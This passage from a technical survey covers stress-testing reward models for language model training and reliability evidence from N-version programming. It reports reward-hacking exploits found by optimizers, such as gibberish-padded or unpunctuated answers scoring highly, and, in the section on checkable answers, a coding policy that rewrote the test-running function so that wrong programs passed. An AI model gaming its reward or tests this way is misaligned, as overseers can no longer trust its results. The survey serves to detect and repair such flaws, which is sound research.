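| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Swapping synonyms and running reinforcement learning for too long had similar success rates, though the methods are very different. Changing the objective made a far bigger difference. In the simulated part of the study, the over-optimized policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM had some advantage in the comparison because it also filtered its responses, keeping those on which the reward models disagreed unusually strongly. Without the filter, its success rate in the simulated setting fell from 93% to 73%. With equal weights on the two reward models, it fell to 16%.

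The exploits depended on the reward model. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one gave them to text without punctuation. If an optimizer found only the punctuation flaw in one model, that result would therefore be little help in deciding what to look for in another.

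Adv-RM combines a search with the kind of comparison that differential testing uses. Like differential testing, it can miss flaws that both reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Ordinary optimization could still find those flaws, so testers have reason to run it alongside Adv-RM.

### Whether exploits and repairs carry over

One optimizer may find an exploit that another would never produce. The 100 tokens that fooled Skywork-1.5B worked on new problems, but Tiwari and colleagues didn't test whether a policy trained with GRPO would adopt them. A tester could find out by adding examples with those tokens to the starting policy's training data, then checking whether GRPO makes the tokens more common or replaces them with an easier exploit.

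Bukharin and colleagues measured whether exploits carry over between reward models. They found that attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly and that none transferred between the two Nemotron models. Transfer between models doesn't measure how much the exploits found by different optimizers overlap on a single reward model. That overlap depends on which exploits each optimizer can reach as well as on the model's flaws.

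Repairs matter more to developers, because a reward model that resists one optimizer will often be used with another. Bukharin and colleagues paired each exploit from Adv-RM with an ordinary answer marked as preferred, added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, Adv-RM no longer succeeded. When they used the repaired reward model for ordinary training, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as before. The repair therefore carried over to a different objective, but they used RLOO as the optimizer both times.

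The failure of Adv-RM after two rounds has at least two possible explanations. The reward model might have few flaws left, or it might have learned to recognize only what Adv-RM tends to produce, like the image classifier that resisted AutoAttack but failed against attacks designed for that classifier. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made later policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the exploits. Attacking the reward model with a different optimizer, such as best-of-n or token search, would help to separate the two explanations, because finding many exploits would mean that training had fixed only the kinds of flaws Adv-RM tends to find.

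Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, found flaws with one method and checked the repaired reward model with others. Their method, REFORM, writes a response one token at a time. To find bad responses with high scores, it starts from a language model trained to prefer the wrong answers. At each position it considers that model's most probable next tokens and picks the token v that maximizes

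$$r(x, [y_{<i}, v]) + \alpha\log\pi_{-}(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The first term is the reward model's score for the unfinished response, and the second keeps the text fluent. REFORM also does the reverse, looking for good responses with low scores. Pathmanathan and Huang then added the failures to the training data, using only 5% of the original pairs as starting points.

REFORM was no better than random text changes or prompts based on known features of the data at finding bad responses that score too high. It was better at finding good responses that score too low. Ordinary optimizers would tend to miss those errors, which can stop a policy from learning good behaviour, because they move away from low-scoring responses.

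The repair carried over to tests that REFORM had not used. Pathmanathan and Huang made responses wordier, repeated or misspelled harmful words, or put them in capital letters. Each change made the original reward model choose the wrong response more often. On average the repaired model was 35% to 45% more robust, but it did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs also fell, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

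They then used both the original and repaired reward models with best-of-16, PPO and DPO. For DPO, the reward model labelled the training pairs. Under all three methods, the repaired model led to answers that were as harmless as with the original or slightly more so, and similarly readable. This is some evidence that a repair based on one search method doesn't cause obvious harm under others.

REFORM comes closer than the other studies to running all four kinds of optimizer on one reward model, since it uses a token-by-token search, best-of-n, PPO and DPO. But Pathmanathan and Huang judged the search by how often it caused scoring errors and the other methods by the average quality of their answers. They compared the two reward models, not the optimizers, and didn't count the exploits that remained. They also stopped PPO early and drew only 16 responses for best-of-n, so neither method had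 much chance of finding the rare exploits that stronger optimization might reach.

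## Telling a flaw from a good answer

Suppose a reward model gives two answers 8 points each, but one has a true quality of 8 and the other has a true quality of 3 and gains 5 points from padding. The scores don't show which answer is padded, and running more optimizers only produces more high-scoring answers to sort. The oracle problem is software testers' name for the difficulty of deciding whether an output is right.

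Stronger search makes the problem worse. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound the amount by which the highest score among K responses overstates true quality. If a reward model's errors on a prompt average zero and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average overstatement is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}$$

This is 2.4 standard deviations for 16 responses and 3.7 for 1,000. Testers need information besides the score to find out how much of a high score is error. The table lists the main candidate sources.

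| Oracle | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Faults a reader notices, including unexpected ones | Faults that accompany good writing or show only across many answers |
| Larger "gold" model | Many errors of a smaller model, at low cost | Errors it shares with the reward model |
| Checkable answers | Wrong results in mathematics, code and factual questions | Whatever the check leaves out |
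| Second reward model | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors common to both |
| Relations between paired inputs | Dependence on a feature that shouldn't matter | Features that nobody thought to vary |

### Human reviewers, gold models and checkable answers

Human reviewers can spot a fault that no one planned for, but whether they report it depends on what they are asked. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a language model whose better answers tended to mention the keyword "AI" and whose worse answers tended not to. They asked people to rank the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer contained the keyword in 36% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 1.3%. The reviewers ranked the answers correctly, but their labels contain no sign that the keyword was unwanted. A tester would learn more by also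 asking reviewers what the highest-scoring answers have in common.

Gold models are much cheaper than using people, which is why Gao and colleagues used one. But a gold model may share errors with the reward model under test. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used a large evaluator trained on the same preferences as its smaller reward models. Because the evaluator and the reward models might make the same errors, the paper added a second evaluator that was not trained on those preferences.

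A gold model's mistakes can also look like flaws in the reward model. Suppose the gold model scores every answer with a bulleted list 2 points too low. Any reward model that scores those answers correctly will appear to overrate them by 2 points. If a tester compares five such reward models with this gold model, all five will seem to have the same flaw.

Afrin and Shihab suggest using two gold models. Write e for the reward model's true error on a response, and η₁ and η₂ for the errors of the two gold models. The tester can observe only e − η₁ and e − η₂. If all three errors average zero and are independent, then

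$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e-\eta_1)(e-\eta_2)\big] = \mathbb{E}[e^2]$$

The gold models' mistakes cancel, leaving the reward model's average squared error, which doesn't identify the bad responses. The method also fails if the gold models make similar mistakes, so Afrin and Shihab recommend pairing a learned judge with an exact check where possible. Two judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so for open-ended work the choice of gold model could reverse the verdict on an answer.

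Using problems with checkable answers avoids much of this uncertainty. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied mathematics for this reason and used the correctness of the final answer as the measure of true quality. This check doesn't measure whether an explanation is clear, and a correct result can follow from bad reasoning. It also needs problems of suitable difficulty. Afrin and Shihab's language model solved none of the programming problems in one set they tried, so the check could not distinguish between its responses.

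Optimizers can exploit a weak check as well. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding task in which the policy learned to write its own version of the function that runs the tests. The grader then ran that function and accepted an incorrect program. A stronger check that used the full set of real tests caught it.

### Relations between paired inputs

Metamorphic testing can find errors without knowing the right output for any single input. Testers change an input in a controlled way and check whether the output changes as it should. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) calls the expected connection between the two changes a metamorphic relation. For example, nobody knows exactly what score an essay deserves, but adding a meaningless sentence shouldn't raise its score, so if the score rises by 2 points, the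 tester has found an error.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to reward models. They took pairs of good and bad responses from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and altered them in 28 ways. Some changes were mechanical, such as adding quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Others imitated everyday noise, such as typos and paraphrases. For code, they added the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one.

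They tested rankings because even a harmless change might justify a slightly different score. An answer wrapped in ten quotation marks is worse style, for instance. If both answers have the quotation marks, though, the better one should still win. With a tilde marking the altered text, the relation is

$$r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l) \iff r(\tilde x,\tilde y_w) > r(\tilde x,\tilde y_l)$$

All ten leading reward models did worse on the altered pairs, and some changes pushed accuracy below chance. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. From the original benchmark alone, we couldn't tell whether a reward model was recognizing correct mathematics or relying partly on the box.

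Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores also made it more robust to other changes. On the benchmark's hard conversations, altering the text lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, down from 16.6 without this training. But accuracy on the unaltered conversations fell from 70.6% to 66.4%.

Checking only which answer ranks higher can miss a drop in the better answer's lead that is too small to reverse the ranking. Suppose a typo reduces the Bradley-Terry probability that the better answer wins from 0.95 to 0.60. The ranking is the same, but the score difference has fallen from about 2.9 points to 0.4, so an optimizer gains much less by choosing the better answer. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the change in this probability for each pair. It divides the average fall by its standard deviation to get an effect size, and tests whether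 chance could explain the fall.

The effect size and the test statistic both matter. With 10,000 pairs, an effect size of 0.03 gives a test statistic of 3, so the effect is statistically significant but probably too small to worry about. Testing many changes also makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one, even if the reward model has no weakness. Zang and colleagues correct for this across their ten kinds of change.

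A relation is useful only if it suits the reward model's purpose. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that extra relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise a score for coverage. Their system generates tests from a description of what a scorer should measure. One test for toxicity adds a remark to a neutral report about a neighbourhood project. The remark contains no swearing but compares the residents' association to a daycare room, so the toxicity score shouldn't fall.

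A generated test can fail in three ways. The proposed relation may not fit the scorer's purpose, the new text may not contain the intended change, or the relation may not hold for that particular text. If each part is right 90% of the time when the earlier parts are right, only 73% of the tests are valid. Ludwick and Hsiao use language models to check all three parts, so a smaller version of the oracle problem remains. Still, their tests for faithfulness to a source ranked 11 judge models much as human labels did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.10 for a system with a fixed list of tests.

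### A reward under paired tests

Paired tests work best when the rules are exact. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) treat a reward as a program and test it before training. The reward is a formula for scoring language models that search a collection of documents and cite passages in their answers. It adds points for good answers and supporting evidence, and subtracts points for costs and rule violations.

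Each test makes one dishonest edit to a recorded answer and compares the scores of the two versions. The edit succeeds if the altered version scores at least as high as the original. On 593 questions, deleting the searches never succeeded, and neither did citing a passage that doesn't exist. But replacing a citation with a real passage that the model had never retrieved succeeded on 4.3% of questions. When Liu and colleagues tried up to eight edits and kept the highest-scoring one, they found failures that a single edit had missed, and the rate rose to 6.7%. It rose to 13.7% with 16 edits per question and another way of choosing passages.

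Finding no failures doesn't establish a failure rate of zero. If n independent questions produce no failure, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 593 questions this is 0.5%. It applies only to the kinds of edit and question in the test.

Liu and colleagues then increased the penalty for citing passages that the model had not retrieved, and the edit no longer worked on any of the 593 questions. With a larger bundle of penalties, the edit still succeeded 3.4% of the time. Some original answers already carried a penalty for citing passages that the dataset's annotators had not marked as evidence, and the dishonest edit removed the penalty by removing the citation. In one case, the edit lost 0.39 points under the simple repair but gained 0.8 back under the larger bundle, so cheating raised the score again. Testers should rerun earlier tests after every repair,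 including repairs that only add penalties.

The repair had little direct effect on training. The violation appeared in only 18 of 58,368 training responses, and the trained policy cited unretrieved sources about as often as before. A paired test can thus expose a real flaw that an optimizer seldom reaches. Testers can also use optimizers' outputs to choose which relations to test. If PPO returns answers full of technical terms, a tester can replace those terms with plain words and score the answers again. Tiwari and colleagues ran this kind of test when they reworded GRPO's mathematical solutions.

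### Disagreement between reward models

Adv-RM searches for answers on which two reward models disagree. Disagreement is less useful as a general warning if reward models often make the same mistake.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each model into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 in each group were about equally accurate.

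Optimization revealed differences between the reward models. On summaries and conversations, two reward models built from different original models picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. The reward models also disagreed more about the policy's answers during RLHF training, when testers need a warning. Reward models built from the same original model agreed more with each other, even about answers that the others scored low.

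Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models into an ensemble, using the average score, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation. Ensembles were harder to exploit than single models, especially when their members came from different original models. But some exploits worked on every member. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote overly long ones. Conversational policies overused a standard answer format. In one case, all the members gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the user.

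Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't expose such shared errors. Write the score from reward model j as s_j = q + e_j, where q is true quality and e_j is the error. For any number h,

$$s_j = q + e_j = (q+h) + (e_j-h)$$

If three reward models each give an answer a score of 8, its true quality could be 8, or it could be 3 with every model overrating it by 5. The models agree equally in both cases, so the tester can't tell the cases apart from the scores alone, and adding more reward models of the same sort wouldn't help. The tester needs outside evidence about the answer's quality or an assumption about the models' errors.

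Correlated errors also limit what an ensemble gains from more members. If J reward models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as this many independent models would:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

In one test, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. If the models' errors are equal in size, this implies a correlation of about 0.56 between them, and even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes would look like errors shared by the four models.

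*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for policies trained on an ensemble of n reward models. If the models' errors are unbiased and independent, the gap between the policy's quality and the best possible shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, the policy learns that bias no matter how large the ensemble is.

Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee independence either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a policy with the average judgment of four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The Qwen evaluator was the policy itself, which weakens the test of independence, but the other three stayed fixed during training and still didn't prevent the decline.

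### When the policy brings the bias

Some unwanted behaviour can spread through optimization even if the reward model doesn't favour it. Hahm and colleagues' language model, described above, included the word "AI" in its better answers whenever a prompt contained "can you". The researchers used this model with four outside reward models that had done well on RewardBench.

Hahm and colleagues first gave each of four reward models 1,000 pairs of answers with similar content, where only one answer contained "AI". All four usually scored the answer without the keyword higher, so they passed this metamorphic test. The researchers then used the same reward models to select from n of the language model's own answers. As n grew from 1 to 16, the share of selected answers containing "AI" rose for all four reward models.

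The two results are compatible. In the matched pairs, the keyword was the main difference. In the language model's own output, the answers with the keyword were also better, and the reward models scored them higher for their quality. A tester who saw only the best-of-n results might conclude that the reward models favor the keyword, and one who saw only the paired test might expect selection to remove it. Checking whether the reward models disagreed would have given no warning, since all four behaved alike.

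The combined system produces a behaviour that nobody wanted, but the four reward models may not be flawed, because they may not have overrated anything. To check whether they favoured the keyword, a tester can remove it from the selected answers and score them again. If a reward model's scores stay the same or rise, it wasn't rewarding the keyword. The tester can also repeat the search from a different starting policy, which should remove any bias that came from the first one.

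Training a reward model on this language model's output did create a flaw. When Hahm and colleagues built preference data from the language model's answers, the reward model trained on that data preferred the answer with the keyword in 77% of the matched pairs. PPO then raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to 100%.

### Why benchmarks don't settle the matter

A benchmark with known good and bad answers may not replace an oracle during each test, because its answers may not resemble those that optimization produces. Kim and colleagues used 14 reward models and 500 mathematics problems to measure how well benchmark results predict what happens under optimization.

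For each problem, a language model wrote 1,024 solutions and each reward model picked its favourite from samples of increasing size. Kim and colleagues drew one curve for the reward model's score and another for the share of correct answers. With g for the first curve, f for the second and d for the square root of the KL divergence, their degree of overoptimization is

$$\gamma = \frac{\int |f(d)-g(d)|\,dd}{\int f(d)\,dd}$$

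When γ is zero, the curves coincide. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored solutions per reward model, so a benchmark that predicted it would save a lot of work. Kim and colleagues tried 16 benchmark designs. The table shows five of them, with r², the share of the variation in γ that each one explains.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Comparison | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | From one version of GPT-4 | One pair | 0.03 |
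| Rewritten by GPT-4o | From one version of GPT-4 | One pair | 0.18 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | From a randomly chosen model | One pair | 0.82 |
| Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | Average over nine pairs | 0.41 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | Correct solutions must outscore all wrong ones | 0.94 |

The first row is RewardBench's design for mathematics, which barely predicted γ. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of the machine-written versions, and the wrong solutions tended to be wordy. A reward model could score well by using such differences. Benchmarks predicted γ better when correct and wrong solutions looked alike and came from many models.

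Even a good predictor of γ may miss differences between optimizers. One design had an r² close to 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for the results of PPO training, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a benchmark only for its match with one optimization method. With 14 reward models and 16 designs, some of the highest r² values may be partly due to chance. The results also come from mathematics, which has a clearer standard of quality than most conversation.

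### The audit-distribution theorem

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves a stricter limit on benchmarks that check repairs. In its theorem, a developer finds that a reward model favours one feature, such as length, and removes that preference. The developer then compares the old and new reward models on a fixed set of prompts and responses, whose makeup is called the audit distribution.

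The theorem holds the reward model, the repair, the audit distribution, the standard of true quality and the KL penalty fixed. It shows that there are four starting policies for which the same repair has four different outcomes:

- Quality improves, and no other unwanted feature changes.
- Quality improves, but another unwanted feature changes too.
- Another unwanted feature changes, and quality falls.
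- Quality falls, with no change in other unwanted features.

Every score that depends only on the audit distribution, including accuracy, win rates and correlations with true quality, is identical in all four cases. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the audit set.

The proof assumes that optimization reaches the reweighted policy π*, that scores and features are bounded, that no measured feature duplicates another, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Most importantly, it assumes that the audit distribution differs from the starting policy's responses, as is true of most public benchmarks.

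An example adapted from the proof shows the mechanism. Each answer has a length L, a confidence of tone C and a correctness A, all measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. True quality equals A. The original reward model scores an answer as L + C + A, and the repaired one scores it as C + A. The three features are independent in the audit distribution.

In the starting policy, the features follow bell curves but may be correlated. Let c be the correlation between length and confidence, and a the correlation between length and correctness, with confidence and correctness uncorrelated. At τ = 1, optimizing the original score gives an average confidence of 1 + c and an average quality of 1 + a. After the repair both averages are 1. (The proof cuts off extreme values to keep the scores bounded, which changes these figures only slightly.)

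| c | a | Confidence before and after | Quality before and after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 | Better answers, but more confident in tone |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.25, 1.0 | Worse answers, and more confident in tone |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.5, 1.0 | Worse answers |

The correlations c and a are properties of the starting policy, so the benchmark contains no information about them and the developer can't use it to determine which row applies.

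Lamparth and colleagues observed a similar shift in a real training run. They trained a language model with GRPO and penalized it for every token. The strongest penalty reduced the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have approved the fix.

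The theorem shows that no such benchmark can always identify a successful repair. It doesn't show that benchmarks usually mislead, and Kim and colleagues' better designs predicted overoptimization quite well. A developer can avoid the theorem's limit if the audit responses come from the starting policy and τ is known. They can then weight each response according to π* and estimate the optimized policy's behaviour without training it. This estimate misses exploits too rare to appear in the sample.

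Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measurements on the optimized policies before and after the repair are enough to tell the four outcomes apart. They recommend using best-of-n or a short PPO or GRPO run with at least two starting policies, and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as quality. They surveyed 30 published repair methods and found none reported with all the evidence needed. Their result supports optimizing against a reward model as part of testing it, but someone still has to judge the quality of what the optimizers produce, and a bias outside the tracked features can go unnoticed.

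### Spending a limited number of checks

Strong checks usually take too many resources to run on every response. Li and colleagues studied how to ration them during GRPO training on coding tasks. A weaker check scores every program, and a strong one can examine only some of the programs that pass. They assume the strong check is reliable.

Their method starts with the prompts for which the fewest programs pass. If k of K programs pass the cheap check and all the others get the same lower reward, each passing program has an advantage of

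$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}$$

With 16 programs, each passing program's advantage is 3.75 if one passes, 1.68 if four pass and 0.56 if twelve pass. A cheating program therefore influences training most when it is the only one to pass, so catching it then does the most good. When the strong check catches a cheating program, the method gives it a reward as far below the ordinary failure reward as the passing reward is above that failure reward. In a group where every passing program cheats, this reverses the push towards cheating. Giving caught programs the ordinary failure reward would only remove that push.

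In one environment, about a quarter of the programs cheated at the start. Checking the least successful groups first reduced cheating almost to zero in all three runs. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, left 36% to 52% of programs cheating late in training and used about twice as many strong checks. In a second environment, the method's results were within about two percentage points of those from checking every passing program, with 28% as many checks.

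Li and colleagues wanted to stop cheating during training, while a stress tester wants to find as many different flaws as possible. The same reasoning still suggests first checking responses that score far above the others for the same prompt. Such a response gets a large advantage, so an error in its score would have a large effect on PPO or GRPO. Checking only these responses would miss exploits that have already become common, because every response to the prompt then scores highly and none stands out.

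A tester with 400 human reviews might use 200 on responses that stand out in this way and 100 on responses that failed a paired test or received conflicting scores from several reward models. The remaining 100 should cover one response to each of 100 random prompts, because reviews of suspicious responses can't show how common a flaw is. If none of those 100 responses contains a flaw, the formula from *HERALD* gives an upper limit of about 3% on the share of responses that do, provided the reviewers would recognize a flaw.

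Proving that errors are small takes far more checks than finding a single error. Afrin and Shihab derived a guaranteed limit on the error of a selected answer. With 80 pairs of responses to mathematics problems, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000 pairs.

Testers get more out of human review when they turn each confirmed exploit into an automatic test. Once a reviewer has established that a reward model gives higher scores for filler, a program can remove similar filler from thousands of other responses and score them again. Reviewers can then focus on the responses whose high scores this exploit doesn't explain.

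## What experiments with N-version programming found

Running several optimizers against one reward model helps most if they don't all miss the same flaws. N-version programming relies on a similar assumption. Its N separately written programs, or versions, receive the same input, and a voter outputs the answer most of them give. A mistake in one version does no harm as long as most of the others get that input right.

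### Why the method needs independent failures

Suppose three versions each fail on a share p of inputs. Their failures are independent if one version's failure on an input makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that at least two fail together, which defeats the vote, is then

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If three versions each fail on 1 in 1,000 inputs, and their failures are independent, a majority vote fails on about 3 in a million, over 300 times less often than a single version. But if all three versions fail on the same inputs, the vote fails as often as any one of them.

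Supporters of N-version programming expected teams that worked separately to make mistakes independently. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990) describes rules that isolate the teams and control communication with them. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps by the time *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption of independent mistakes. The system disconnected if the two programs' outputs differed too much. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other, as in differential testing, and one suggested ordering versions by mail from hobbyists.

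### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and then determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult books but not each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

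Every version then ran on the same million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 true-or-false results differed from those of a trusted "gold" program. Six of the 27 versions never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. Knight and Leveson estimate that the million tests correspond to about twenty years of use.

To see how often versions should fail together by chance, write p_i for the failure rate of version i. If failures are independent, the probabilities that no version fails, exactly one fails, and more than one fails are

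$$P_0=\prod_{i=1}^{27}(1-p_i),\qquad P_1=P_0\sum_{i=1}^{27}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},\qquad P_{\text{more}}=1-P_0-P_1$$

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on a software engineering blog, calculates that this gives about 127 coincident failures in a million tests. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. On 551 inputs exactly two versions failed, on 343 three did, and on two inputs eight of the 27 failed together. With n for the number of tests and K for the number of coincident failures, their test statistic was

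$$z=\frac{K-nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}}=100.51$$

A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Some pairs failed on the same inputs much more often than the total suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on 936 inputs overall, so if the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be only 0.3.

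People who work entirely separately will still fail together if some inputs are harder for everyone, as in a probability model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. The result therefore doesn't mean that the students influenced each other. The independence model leaves out this difference in difficulty, because it assumes that every input is equally likely to make a given version fail.

### Shared mistakes and shared failures

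Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them appeared in two or more versions. The faults that appeared in only one version were often slips. One program used `y[i]` where it needed `y[j]`, which caused 1,297 failures even though the program had passed its 200 tests.

Many of the shared faults were subtler. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the cosine barely changes for angles near zero, so a computer with limited precision can treat two different small angles as equal. More than one student also forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at the chosen point can be either 0° or 180°, and checked for only one of these.

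Versions that made the same mistake didn't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it caused more than one of them to fail on only eight inputs. The straight-line mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed on every input where the second did.

Different mistakes can also cause failures on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that some apparently unrelated errors caused correlated failures. They concluded that certain special cases cause trouble in several parts of a solution. Comparing faults in the code therefore can't establish whether two versions will fail together.

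Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes another cause, called error masking. Many programs run several checks and answer yes if any of them succeeds. A mistake in one check affects the answer only when all the other checks come out negative. Suppose that happens on a share P₀ of inputs, and that versions A and B contain unrelated mistakes that occur on shares a and b of inputs. The mistakes reach the output at rates of aP₀ and bP₀, and reach it together at a rate of abP₀. The ratio of the actual coincident failure rate to the rate under independence is

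$$D=\frac{abP_0}{(aP_0)(bP_0)}=\frac{1}{P_0}$$

If P₀ is 5%, the versions fail together 20 times as often as independence predicts, even though their mistakes are unrelated. The anti-missile program contains many such combinations of checks. Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case, with ratios of ten to a hundred possible. The ratio for versions 8 and 20 was over 1,000, so masking alone probably doesn't explain why they failed together so often.

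Dependence between programs' failures can also make a system more reliable. In a study of reactor protection programs, Bishop and colleagues found pairs of faults that never caused failures together, because one program could only err by giving a 1 and the other by giving a 0. Littlewood and Miller had shown in theory that using different development methods could make coincident failures rarer than if the programs failed independently.

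### The dispute

Avizienis and several former students rejected the 1986 result. They argued that the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Only one identical pair appeared among the 82 faults found before acceptance, and one more among the five faults found in later testing.

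In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults differ from coincident failures, and that the UCLA researchers had not tested whether failures were independent. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. Knight and Leveson had deliberately omitted such instructions from theirs.

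They also defended the quality of their programs, which had an average failure rate of 0.07%. The rate in an earlier UCLA experiment was 27%, although the inputs in that experiment may have been unusually hard. They defended the use of students by noting that one participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience had faults whose failures correlated with those of a student with no professional experience.

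Joseph, one of the critics, objected that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the versions make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any failure by a majority. The distinction could matter for a program that outputs a number, since two wrong numbers may differ and the voter can detect the disagreement. But the versions in this experiment output 241 true-or-false results, each with only one possible wrong value, so versions that got the same result wrong always agreed. Knight and Leveson repeated the vote separately for each result, and the outcome was the same.

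The best answer to the critics came from a NASA experiment in which teams from four universities wrote 20 programs. The experiment included Kelly, another of the critics, and its development method closely resembled UCLA's. The NASA group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The critics were right that a better process can reduce the damage. Bishop reports a later flight-control experiment that controlled the specification more strictly and did much more testing. Seven of its 12 versions were free of known faults after a first acceptance test, and 11 after a second. Whether faults coincide matters much less when most versions have none. But this doesn't establish that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify that assumption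 at the reliability life-critical systems need. For aircraft, Knight and Leveson give the usual requirement as at most one critical failure in a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years.

### The same program written by coding agents

Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the method. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, covering five agent systems, 23 models, and Python, Rust and Pascal. Forty-eight combinations produced programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, 12 never produced the required file.

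The table compares the two experiments. The voting figures are averages over every possible group of three versions. The last row is calculated from the individual versions' failure rates.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Most failures by one version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
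| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one version | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a three-version vote | 37 | 131 |
| The same vote if failures were independent | About 1 | About 0.3 |

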